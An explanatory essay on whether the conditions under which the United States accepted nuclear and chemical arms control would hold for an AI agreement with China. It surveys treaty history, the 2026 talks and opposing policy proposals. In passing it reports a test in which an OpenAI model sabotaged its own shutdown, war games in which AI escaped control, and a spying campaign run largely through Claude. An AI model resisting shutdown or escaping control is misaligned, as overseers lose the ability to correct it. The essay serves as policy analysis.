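# Would AI agreements meet the conditions under which the United States accepted arms control?

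## What the United States accepted, and what an AI agreement would ask of it

In arms control, potential enemies agree to limit their weapons or military activities to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. The United States has practised it on and off for two centuries, most heavily during its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It has scrapped whole classes of missile, capped its long-range nuclear forces and let Soviet, Russian and international inspectors into its bases and factories. It has also rejected agreements that its own diplomats helped to write. People who want an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), most likely with China, often cite the agreements the United States accepted as proof that one is possible. How much these precedents prove depends on why the United States accepted them and whether the same reasons would apply to AI.

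The usual definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, which defines the term broadly, by its aims. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of when rivals sign such agreements, includes limits on the number or type of weapons, on where forces may deploy and on how they may use their arms, as well as measures against accidental war or surprise attack, such as a telephone hotline. Diplomats usually call a hotline a confidence-building measure, because it reduces misunderstanding without changing either side's capabilities, and reserve "arms control" for agreements that impose restraints. The narrower sense matters more for AI, because the United States readily accepts hotlines but seldom accepts limits.

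Even under the broad definition, arms control agreements are rare, and rivals usually have none. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states, and her count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

### Signing, ratifying and letting inspectors in

Accepting a treaty can mean signing it, ratifying it, or admitting inspectors. Signing commits the president's administration to the text. Ratifying binds the country in law, and the president can do it only after two-thirds of the senators present consent. Admitting inspectors goes further, because it lets foreign officials enter American sites to check whether the United States is complying.

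That last step has greater drawbacks than the other two. Inspections take money and staff, and, as Vaynman points out, they can show a rival things outside the deal that could help it in a later war. In February 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh how intrusive they wanted inspections to be against the effect on American security. For decades the United States avoided the problem by relying on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence) to monitor a rival without entering its territory.

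The three steps do not always come in order. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, to try out ways of checking a 1974 treaty that the Senate did not approve until 1990. The main cases look like this:

| Agreement | What it restrained | How far the United States went |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | Signed and ratified; no inspectors |
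| SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles; defences against such missiles | Signed both; Congress approved the first and the Senate the second; no inspectors; left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Signed, ratified and admitted Soviet inspectors; withdrew in 2019 |
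| START (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty), 1991 | Long-range nuclear forces, to 6,000 warheads a side under the treaty's counting rules | Signed, ratified and admitted inspectors; expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Signed, ratified in 1997 and admitted international inspectors, to private plants as well |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range nuclear forces, to 1,550 deployed warheads a side | Signed, ratified and admitted Russian inspectors; expired on 5 February 2026 |
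| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | Signed; the Senate refused consent in 1999 |
| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, 2001 | Nothing new; it would have added declarations and visits to a 1972 ban that has no inspectors | Rejected the draft before anyone could sign it |

Until 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union chose limits that each could monitor from outside the other's territory. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground nuclear tests, largely because the two countries could not agree on how many inspections a full ban would need. The INF Treaty, signed that year, allowed on-site inspections, and Soviet inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant in Utah.

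Acceptance also tends not to last. Of the six entries that the United States ratified or approved, only the 1963 test ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention still bind it. New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Before it lapsed, inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for negotiated limits, writes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Donald Trump made no attempt to negotiate a successor and turned down President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked one out. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. As of December 2026, no negotiations with either country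 had begun.

### Five conditions, and how little the record can prove

Five circumstances are often said to explain why the United States accepted arms control. Each explanation is a hypothesis based on a handful of cases, most of them involving the same rival.

1. A peer rival took on the same terms. Washington gave up a capability when a country of comparable strength gave up the same one.
2. Both sides were vulnerable. Neither could escape grave harm by building more weapons, so each gained if both held back.
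3. Monitors could count the objects. A missile silo or a submarine is large, slow to build and visible from orbit, or to an inspector with a list.
4. Industry supported the agreement, or at least did not fight it, as chemical makers supported their convention and drug makers resisted the biological protocol.
5. The president bargained with the Senate, and gave senators commitments in return for their votes.

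A list like this comes from looking for what the successful treaties had in common, which cannot show that those features led to acceptance. If the United States had a peer rival every time it accepted a treaty, but also when it refused one, then the presence of a rival does not explain the difference. The comparison has to include the refusals, and including them makes the conditions for acceptance less clear.

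Russia and China, which could both destroy American cities, signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. Seismometers can detect underground explosions, although senators doubted that they would catch very small ones. The first two conditions therefore held, and the third largely did, but the Senate still rejected the treaty. The biological protocol is unhelpful in a different way, because nearly every condition was missing. The United States faced no rival of equal strength in the negotiations, a laboratory that grows germs for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon, and the companies objected. Any of these could have caused the protocol to fail. Five conditions that each hold or fail can combine in 32 ways, and the table's eight rows can cover at most eight of them.

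Some of the agreements the United States accepted are also hard to explain mainly by the presence of a peer rival. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Soviet Union had been gone for more than five years, and the convention bound Belgium on the same terms as Russia.

The end of New START is probably the most awkward case for anyone who thinks the conditions are enough. In February 2026 Russia was still a nuclear equal, each country could still destroy the other, missiles and bombers could still be counted, and Russia was offering to continue. A defender of the conditions can answer that the set of peers had changed, and that Washington no longer saw the point of a limit that left China out. That may be right, but it raises another difficulty, because a state that is behind does not want a treaty to keep it there. China has a little over 600 warheads, against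 more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives that gap as the reason China has less motivation to accept limits. In AI the United States is ahead, so it would face the same problem from the leader's side.

The list may also be incomplete. Missiles had been countable from space for more than twenty years before the INF Treaty, and both sides had been vulnerable for about as long, so neither fact explains why Soviet inspectors arrived in 1988 and not in 1972. Vaynman argues that governments accept close monitoring when they are unsure whether a rival will cooperate. A government that is sure its rival will cheat won't sign an agreement, and one that is sure its rival will comply doesn't need inspections. When the odds seem roughly even, a closely monitored agreement becomes worth the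 risk, because cooperation might work and inspections limit the damage if it doesn't. In her account, the most common source of this doubt is political upheaval inside the rival country.

The INF talks fit Vaynman's argument well. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued over how much verification to demand and whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. He signed the treaty three months later. If Vaynman is right, an AI agreement could meet all five conditions and still be delayed until the timing is right, or could be reached when the conditions look poor.

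### What there is to restrain in AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level yet reached. It is a very large file of numbers, which a company produces in a training run. For weeks or months, tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres process text, computer code and images, and a program keeps adjusting the numbers until the model answers questions and carries out tasks well. Engineers measure the computing power used in a run, called its compute, by counting arithmetic operations. The largest runs take more than 10^26 operations.

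The chips used to train a model are expensive and bulky, they use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But the finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy quickly and run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Engineers also keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. A model that companies pay for because it finds flaws in their software will also find flaws in an enemy's software. An agreement could apply to the chips, the training runs, the finished models or their uses, but outsiders can observe some of these much more easily than others.

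Proposals range widely, but three agreements of rising ambition cover most of the ground.

The most modest AI agreement would require notice of incidents. Each government would tell the other when, for example, a model had escaped its developer's control or caused a serious cyberattack that nobody ordered, so that the other would not mistake an accident for an attack. In a close precedent, Washington and Moscow agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidental or unexplained incidents involving nuclear weapons. Such an agreement does not limit capabilities or require inspections, and a president can make it without the Senate. But the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and each would have to admit to its own.

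A second agreement would require each side to declare every training run above a compute threshold, with its place, dates and number of chips, and to let the other side or an international body check the declarations. Companies could still train whatever they liked. START relied partly on similar exchanges of data on missiles and bombers, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires private plants to declare what they make. Because the duty would fall mainly on companies, Congress would have to pass a law to compel them, and the checks would bring foreign inspectors or their instruments into American data centres. The agreement would therefore require the most demanding of the three kinds of acceptance even before it limited any training.

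The third is a cap, which bans training runs above a certain size, or a pause, which bans all training runs for a certain time. It needs everything that the second agreement needs, plus confidence that no run is going on in secret. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would lose a warning, but if China secretly trained a far stronger model while American companies complied, the United States might lose its lead. It would have only a short response window, the time between the start of a breach and the point at which the breach becomes decisive. A cap would also require the United States to stop training the largest models, which it currently does better than anyone else.

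### Where the talks with China stand

The announcements from Washington and Beijing so far go part of the way toward the first agreement. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out American export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The meeting was part of a trade negotiation, and China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

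President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. It ended without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted. The two governments then issued separate statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The statements did not quite match, even on what to call the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and reported that the two sides had agreed on the term, but the Chinese statement used "AI" throughout.

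Neither statement specified when to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. The 1971 nuclear agreement did specify which incidents called for contact. The firmer promise in September was to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' militaries, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

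The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping them subject to human judgment. This exchange would be new and possibly useful, since neither side can assess the other's safety work from outside, but it would not place limits on either country. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. In September, Trump had explained that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

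Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The closest thing to a restraint was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described in a television interview a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives two versions of it from that interview. One is that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

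The first of those wordings would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might not. Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding goes further, but nobody has specified how far. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, as of the end of November, neither government had explained how it would work. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether a person or a program approved a strike.

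Washington was meanwhile restraining China by other means. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. After the trip, Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The United States imposes these export controls alone and accepts no limits in return, so they are not arms control. But they compete with arms control, because a government that believes it can hold a rival back by withholding chips has less reason to accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the rival.

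Nuclear arms control made little more progress in Shenzhen, even though its methods of counting and inspecting weapons are decades old. Trump, Xi and Putin met there on the same day and issued a joint declaration, but Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that it contained no reductions and no timetable for negotiations. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have tariffs and the trade truce to discuss.

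## Two opposed answers: the conditions are absent, or they can be created

The talks of autumn 2026 left the United States and China free to train whatever AI models they like. American writers disagree about whether Washington should seek limits, and in July two groups gave opposite advice within a week. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published Plan A, in which the two countries hold back superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task) until 2040. Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) advised Washington to reject any such agreement and cut China off from the means of competing. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia,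 and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.

Neither group thinks the two governments are ready for a limit on AI today. The AI Futures Project believes they could become ready within a few years, while Dodge and Hochberg believe that even trying would hurt the United States.

### An earlier view: limits on some military uses

Both positions go well beyond what specialists were discussing a few years before. In October 2022, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control since antiquity in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They traced success to the desirability and feasibility of control. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how inhumane or destabilising governments think it is. For example, states have come much closer to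 giving up poison gas than nuclear weapons because gas is less useful to them, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep to it and check on each other, and how many of them have to agree.

By these standards AI as a whole was a poor candidate for arms control. Scharre and Lamberth compared it to electricity, and thought a pledge of "no AI" would make as little sense as a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". But states in that period banned particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, without trying to control chemistry. States today might likewise agree to ban particular military uses of AI.

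Checking compliance would be difficult, since a missile with AI guidance can look the same as one without it, and a state could change the software as soon as inspectors left. CNAS listed four possible approaches: intrusive inspections, limits on visible features such as size and payload, rules on a system's observable behavior, and restrictions on computing hardware. A year later, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre judged the prospect difficult but not impossible. They expected states to comply mainly from fear that a rival would respond to a breach in kind, whatever the agreement's legal status.

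Henry Kissinger, who had helped negotiate SALT I, and the political scientist Graham Allison urged Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss AI arms control face to face (*The Path to AI Arms Control*, 2023). They also urged the presidents to appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them, and to work towards an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. They saw an opportunity because only two countries could train the most advanced models. But they also saw three differences from nuclear weapons: private companies were developing AI, nobody could count it, and it was advancing too fast for negotiations that last decades.

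Kissinger and Allison, however, dismissed a pause. They argued that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Other Americans have since drafted agreements that would require great powers to do this.

### The case for refusing

Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI does not suit arms control, which works by counting weapons and capping their number. The same AI model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, and an inspector would find it unchanged from one use to the next. In their view, governments that treat AI as a class of weapon therefore commit a "category error". They say countries are really competing over an industrial base of chips, chip factories, electricity and engineers. Because ordinary business relies on the same base, a limit on military AI would also limit the economy.

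Dodge and Hochberg also argue that an agreement would help China. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for global rules on AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. They see this as the strategy of a country that is behind. China trails in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so rules that slow everyone down would help it catch up, especially if it kept working in secret. An international body could also pass American technology to China. They cite President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which spread nuclear knowledge for civilian purposes, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. They also doubt that China means what it proposes. A few months after Li's speech, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign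 against about thirty targets.

Dodge and Hochberg also expect that only the United States would comply, because American courts would enforce a treaty's rules against American companies, while China's Communist Party stands above the law and could ignore them. They see the same pattern in Soviet arms control and in China's trade agreements, from which they say Beijing has taken the benefits while avoiding the obligations. Better inspections, they argue, would not have stopped Germany from rearming after the Treaty of Versailles, because the other powers knew it was breaking the treaty and lacked the will to stop it. They add that a country that cheats keeps learning about the banned weapons after a country that complies has stopped.

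The historical evidence is mixed on whether a country keeps complying after its opponent stops. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied breaches of the laws of war in 48 conflicts and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. That suggests the United States would not comply alone for long. But Lamberth and Scharre add that democratic institutions can keep a country to its treaties for a while after an opponent has broken them, which is the asymmetry Dodge and Hochberg fear.

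Much of this case comes from the strategist Colin Gray. Dodge and Hochberg extend the argument of his 1972 article, *The Arms Race Is About Politics*, to races in technology. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), Gray argued that adversaries with opposed strategic cultures cannot agree on limits that matter. On this view, states arm because their aims conflict. A treaty that restricts the weapons leaves that conflict in place, so each side has a reason to look for a way around it, and treaties are easiest to get between countries that hardly need them.

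Dodge and Hochberg hold that American and Chinese aims for the world order are "fundamentally at odds", and give China's planning for an invasion of Taiwan as an example. On Gray's view, a peer rival, countable objects and a willing Senate would matter little while that conflict of aims lasts. The INF Treaty counts against his thesis, because the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they signed it in 1987. But a follower of Gray can answer that Mikhail Gorbachev was already changing what the Soviet Union wanted.

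Dodge and Hochberg propose denying China the inputs to advanced AI instead of negotiating a treaty. American and allied companies control the machines that make advanced chips, many of the chip designs and much of the skilled workforce. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good enforcement could make it ten. They would bar China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from hardware, software, rented computing and expertise, while American companies developed AI as fast as they could. This plan would not depend on China's consent or honesty. They concede that the present controls leak. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents, for example, found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

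The case depends on China cheating on a scale that matters and the United States failing to notice or respond. It also depends on denial holding China back for longer than it spurs China to build its own chips, and on an American lead being safe for Americans. On that last point, Dodge and Hochberg describe a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when not explicitly told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when told to. They accept that stopping the spread of such systems is extremely important, but hold that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. That would work only if the country could control the AI it built.

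### The case for creating the conditions

Advocates of an agreement have drafted its terms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote articles for a treaty, with a preamble modelled on that of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI escaping human control. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced Plan A, a year-by-year story in which the American government makes only good choices and other governments behave as they normally would. *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction.

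| | Draft treaty, November 2025 | Plan A, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | The United States and China lead; all other countries, if possible; those outside may not own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence | The United States and China first, then every country with a major AI programme or a part in making chips |
| What it limits | Bans training runs above 10^24 operations; requires approval for those above 10^22; bans research that leads towards superintelligence | Bans runaway progress by AI systems that do AI research; sets a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
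| How the parties check | Locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect the sites; interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | Control the supply of new chips jointly; audit each other's data centres; publish the records of training |
| When it ends | No date; when experts agree that superintelligence would be safe, possibly after decades | Development pauses in the mid-2030s and resumes around 2040, or later if the safety problems remain |

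Of the two, the draft treaty is much stricter. Its ban begins at less than a hundredth of the compute used in today's largest training runs, and would have covered DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They add the ban on research because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working.

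Plan A allows AI to keep advancing, but more slowly. According to Gan's (2026) summary in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the two countries reach their deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI is roughly as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Companies would still compete and sell their products, and customers' use of AI would remain private. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the deal has a planned end because arms control agreements tend to collapse, as New START recently did, and because cheap hardware will eventually be enough to train dangerous models. The two countries therefore have a decade or two to make AI safe.

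Its oddest provision covers a breakdown of the deal. Both countries would keep building data centres while the deal held, so they could race faster than before if it failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sets out a remedy in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country would be able to destroy the other's new computing capacity. The chips might need a regular code from the rival to keep running, or the United States might build its new centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the other could seize them without bombing anyone's cities. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such exposed assets could tempt either side to strike first in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence avoids that temptation with forces that can survive an attack.

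Scher and colleagues argue that rivals would agree to a treaty because they share a danger. If superintelligence built anywhere could escape control and kill people everywhere, neither the United States nor China would be safe after winning the race, and each would need the other to stop. A pause by the United States alone would achieve little, since they estimate a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade a government to agree. They admit that in 2025 neither government was worried enough, and that their treaty would give up the American lead. But they expect leaders who understood the risk would act, and they propose starting with modest steps towards transparency.

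Kokotajlo cites a precedent for such a change of mind. Washington and Moscow were close to being enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and they then planned a war together, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American atomic bomb project. His group has run about a hundred war games on AI, and in a fair number of them the players for the United States and China agreed to an emergency shutdown, though usually too late, after an AI had already escaped control. He told 80,000 Hours that even Americans who doubt an AI would escape control have reason to want a deal, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might become dictator of the United States, and a rival about to lose the race might start a war.

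Concentrated chip supply is meant to make up for the lack of countable weapons. A few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design the chips, and a few factories in the United States, China and Taiwan make them. Most of the chips sit in data centres that are too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. A secret programme that used the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the project puts such a programme's chance of success below 10 per cent.

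A sceptic may think that a small hidden programme could move much faster than that. Kokotajlo replies that, if so, today's giant data centres could reach superintelligence within months, and the world without an agreement is even more dangerous. This does not answer an objection a reader raised on the AI Futures Project's blog, that China would gain from a deal even if its secret programme failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States.

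Alexander grants part of that point but thinks it favours the plan, because China is losing the race and so should prefer an enforced tie. Dodge and Hochberg agree that a slowdown would suit China, and conclude that the United States should refuse one. Kokotajlo suspects that Washington would be harder to persuade than Beijing, because a country in the lead tends to believe it can safely carry on. He has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers learn so much from American models that slowing American development would slow China's too.

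This case requires leaders in both countries to accept the danger before a disaster proves it. Advanced AI must also keep needing large numbers of chips, or the research ban must work. The response window must stay long enough for each country to act, and Gan shows in a formal model how the window could shrink during a pause. Kokotajlo's group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. He defends the plan by arguing that the alternatives are worse.

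### Five points of disagreement

Both camps think that China is behind, that a handful of companies control the supply of chips, and that neither government should rely on the other's good faith. They disagree on five other points.

1. Can rivals limit what matters most while their political aims conflict? Dodge and Hochberg follow Gray and answer no. Kokotajlo thinks that a common threat can override the conflict, as it did in 1941. Germany, however, had attacked the Soviet Union and then declared war on the United States, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts.

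2. Is the greater threat a Chinese lead in AI, or AI that no government controls? If it is a Chinese lead, every month of American delay has a cost. If American companies cannot control what they build, a longer lead brings the danger closer.

3. Does a count of chips reveal enough about capability? Nobody in this dispute proposes to count models. Scher and his colleagues would count the hardware instead, which they think is practical because training needs thousands of expensive chips. Dodge and Hochberg deny that computing time, finished models or engineering talent can be inspected or capped.

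4. How much could a cheat gain? Under export controls, a smuggled chip narrows the American lead slightly. Under a treaty the same chip would be worth more to China, because American companies would have stopped. Plan A's supporters think that the hidden share would be too small to matter for years, while Dodge and Hochberg doubt that Washington would act on a breach even if it found one.

5. Should the United States use its hold over chips to keep China behind, or trade it for limits on both countries? Each use gets in the way of the other. Joint control would give Beijing a say over the supply that Dodge and Hochberg want to close to it. Badly enforced export controls, in turn, encourage smuggling, and Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unable to say where its chips are, and so unable to prove that it was keeping an agreement.

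## A third answer: the United States signed for other reasons

Dodge and Hochberg think AI lacks the conditions for arms control, and the AI Futures Project thinks governments could create them. Some Cold War scholars doubt that such conditions explain why the United States signed its treaties. John Maurer and James Cameron, who worked from government memos and White House tapes, describe presidents who accepted limits because Congress would not fund the alternative, or because the terms hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States. Jane Vaynman finds that agreements tend to follow political upheaval.

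### How Washington came to sign the ABM Treaty

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that people want arms control for different reasons because they disagree about what causes war. Those who blame arms makers and their political influence want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first want stability, and would limit such weapons while leaving each side able to retaliate. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage over them, and would use a treaty to hold them back, for example by setting an equal limit on a weapon that the rival makes better. Maurer thinks that the evidence cannot show who is right, and that treaties succeed when people with different purposes can support the same text.

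His main example is the 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences. The idea began with President Lyndon Johnson, who was already paying for the Vietnam War and a large programme of social reform. He did not want to pay for a race in missile defences too, but he feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone. He therefore proposed a limit on both American and Soviet defences. By the time Soviet leaders agreed to talks, he was about to leave office.

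His successor, Richard Nixon, had promised voters a missile defence. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually let the United States build a far better system than the Soviet Union could. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites across the country. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban such systems. In August the Senate split 50–50 on money for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

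That fight changed the Pentagon's position. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for more than the two sites in the first phase, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. The State Department wanted a low limit for a different reason: it thought missile defences were dangerous no matter who had them. In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

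Within months, senators seemed willing to fund more sites if they protected American missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. The Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one, and American negotiators later came down to two for one. The department then proposed placing thousands of small interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers, and the treaty allowed each country two sites. The United States settled for equality because Congress had refused to fund a large American system and the Soviet Union had refused a smaller share.

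The Pentagon still hoped to gain an advantage. The United States kept the right to run a site and test its components, even though a complete ban would have made Soviet cheating easier to detect. It could also research more advanced defences, but not test them. Officials in the Pentagon and the White House insisted on a clause that let either country leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. They expected the treaty to hold back Soviet defences while American technology improved and Congress changed its mind. The treaty gave supporters of stability immediate limits while leaving supporters of advantage with options for later. Maurer therefore sees George W. Bush's withdrawal, announced in December 2001, as the natural end of the original bargain.

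### Presidents who still wanted superiority

Cameron's book *The Double Game* (2017) covers the same years from inside the White House and examines why the United States went from nuclear superiority in the early 1960s to accepting parity in 1972. *The Demise of America's First Missile Defense System* (Cameron, Hershberg and Kassenova, 2018) summarizes the book's argument that three presidents used the language of strategy to hide their real beliefs about the arms race.

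Rusty Allison (2019), reviewing the book in *Allison on Cameron, 'The Double Game'*, traces US policy through three presidents. John F. Kennedy called for superiority against his own beliefs because it won public support and made him look tough. Johnson kept up the same language although he wanted to spend the money on reform at home, and the Vietnam War then brought heavy pressure to cut military budgets. Nixon firmly opposed parity, but he inherited a Congress and a public that had lost patience, and he gave up his missile defence plans in return for limits on both sides. The United States thus officially accepted mutual vulnerability under a president who disliked the idea. Both countries had already been vulnerable for years, but the president's chance of getting money to look for a way to end that vulnerability had changed.

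In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Cameron extends the argument to the START talks. American and Soviet negotiators both said they wanted "strategic stability", which originally meant that neither side could gain by striking first. Ronald Reagan's officials applied the term mainly to the Soviet Union's large land-based missiles. In 1980 about 75 per cent of Soviet long-range warheads were on land-based missiles, against 24 per cent of American ones, so cuts to such missiles would fall mostly on the Soviet side. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had discovered a new concept of stability, "namely, Soviet heavy missiles". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately told Reagan much the same: "We want to affect their force structure."

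Cameron compares the American and Soviet positions in 1985 with the 1991 treaty on five disputed issues. The United States got what it wanted on three and most of what it wanted on a fourth. The treaty halved the number of the Soviet Union's heaviest missiles, from 308 to 154, and put no new limits on American missile defences. It counted the main American bomber as carrying ten cruise missiles, though the bomber could carry 20, and counted a bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles as carrying a single warhead. An internal Soviet analysis found that, under the nominal ceiling of 6,000 warheads, the United States could deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

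The Americans refused any real limit on cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, partly because nobody could tell a nuclear one from a conventional one. Secretary of State James Baker wrote in 1990 that the United States could not let START limit its conventional forces. The two countries only declared how many nuclear cruise missiles they would deploy at sea, with no way to check the numbers. The Soviet Union won the fifth issue and kept its mobile missiles, although new restrictions on where they could be based made them easier to find.

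Mikhail Gorbachev knew how uneven the bargain was, and told Baker that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". But he thought small advantages meant nothing when each country could destroy the other, and he needed to cut military spending to save his economic reforms. By the summer of 1991 he also hoped for Western aid. Some of the American victories also suited Moscow, because experts in his foreign ministry wanted to rely less on large land-based missiles anyway, since these were vulnerable to attack.

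### Why doubt can produce a treaty

Vaynman focuses more on timing and on the doubt that political upheaval creates about a rival. In her model, the rival has either a strong or a weak incentive to cheat. A government is confident about which it faces if it puts the chance of a strong incentive at 90 or 10 per cent, and most uncertain at 50 per cent. Upheaval can move a confident government's estimate towards 50 per cent without convincing it that the rival has become friendly.

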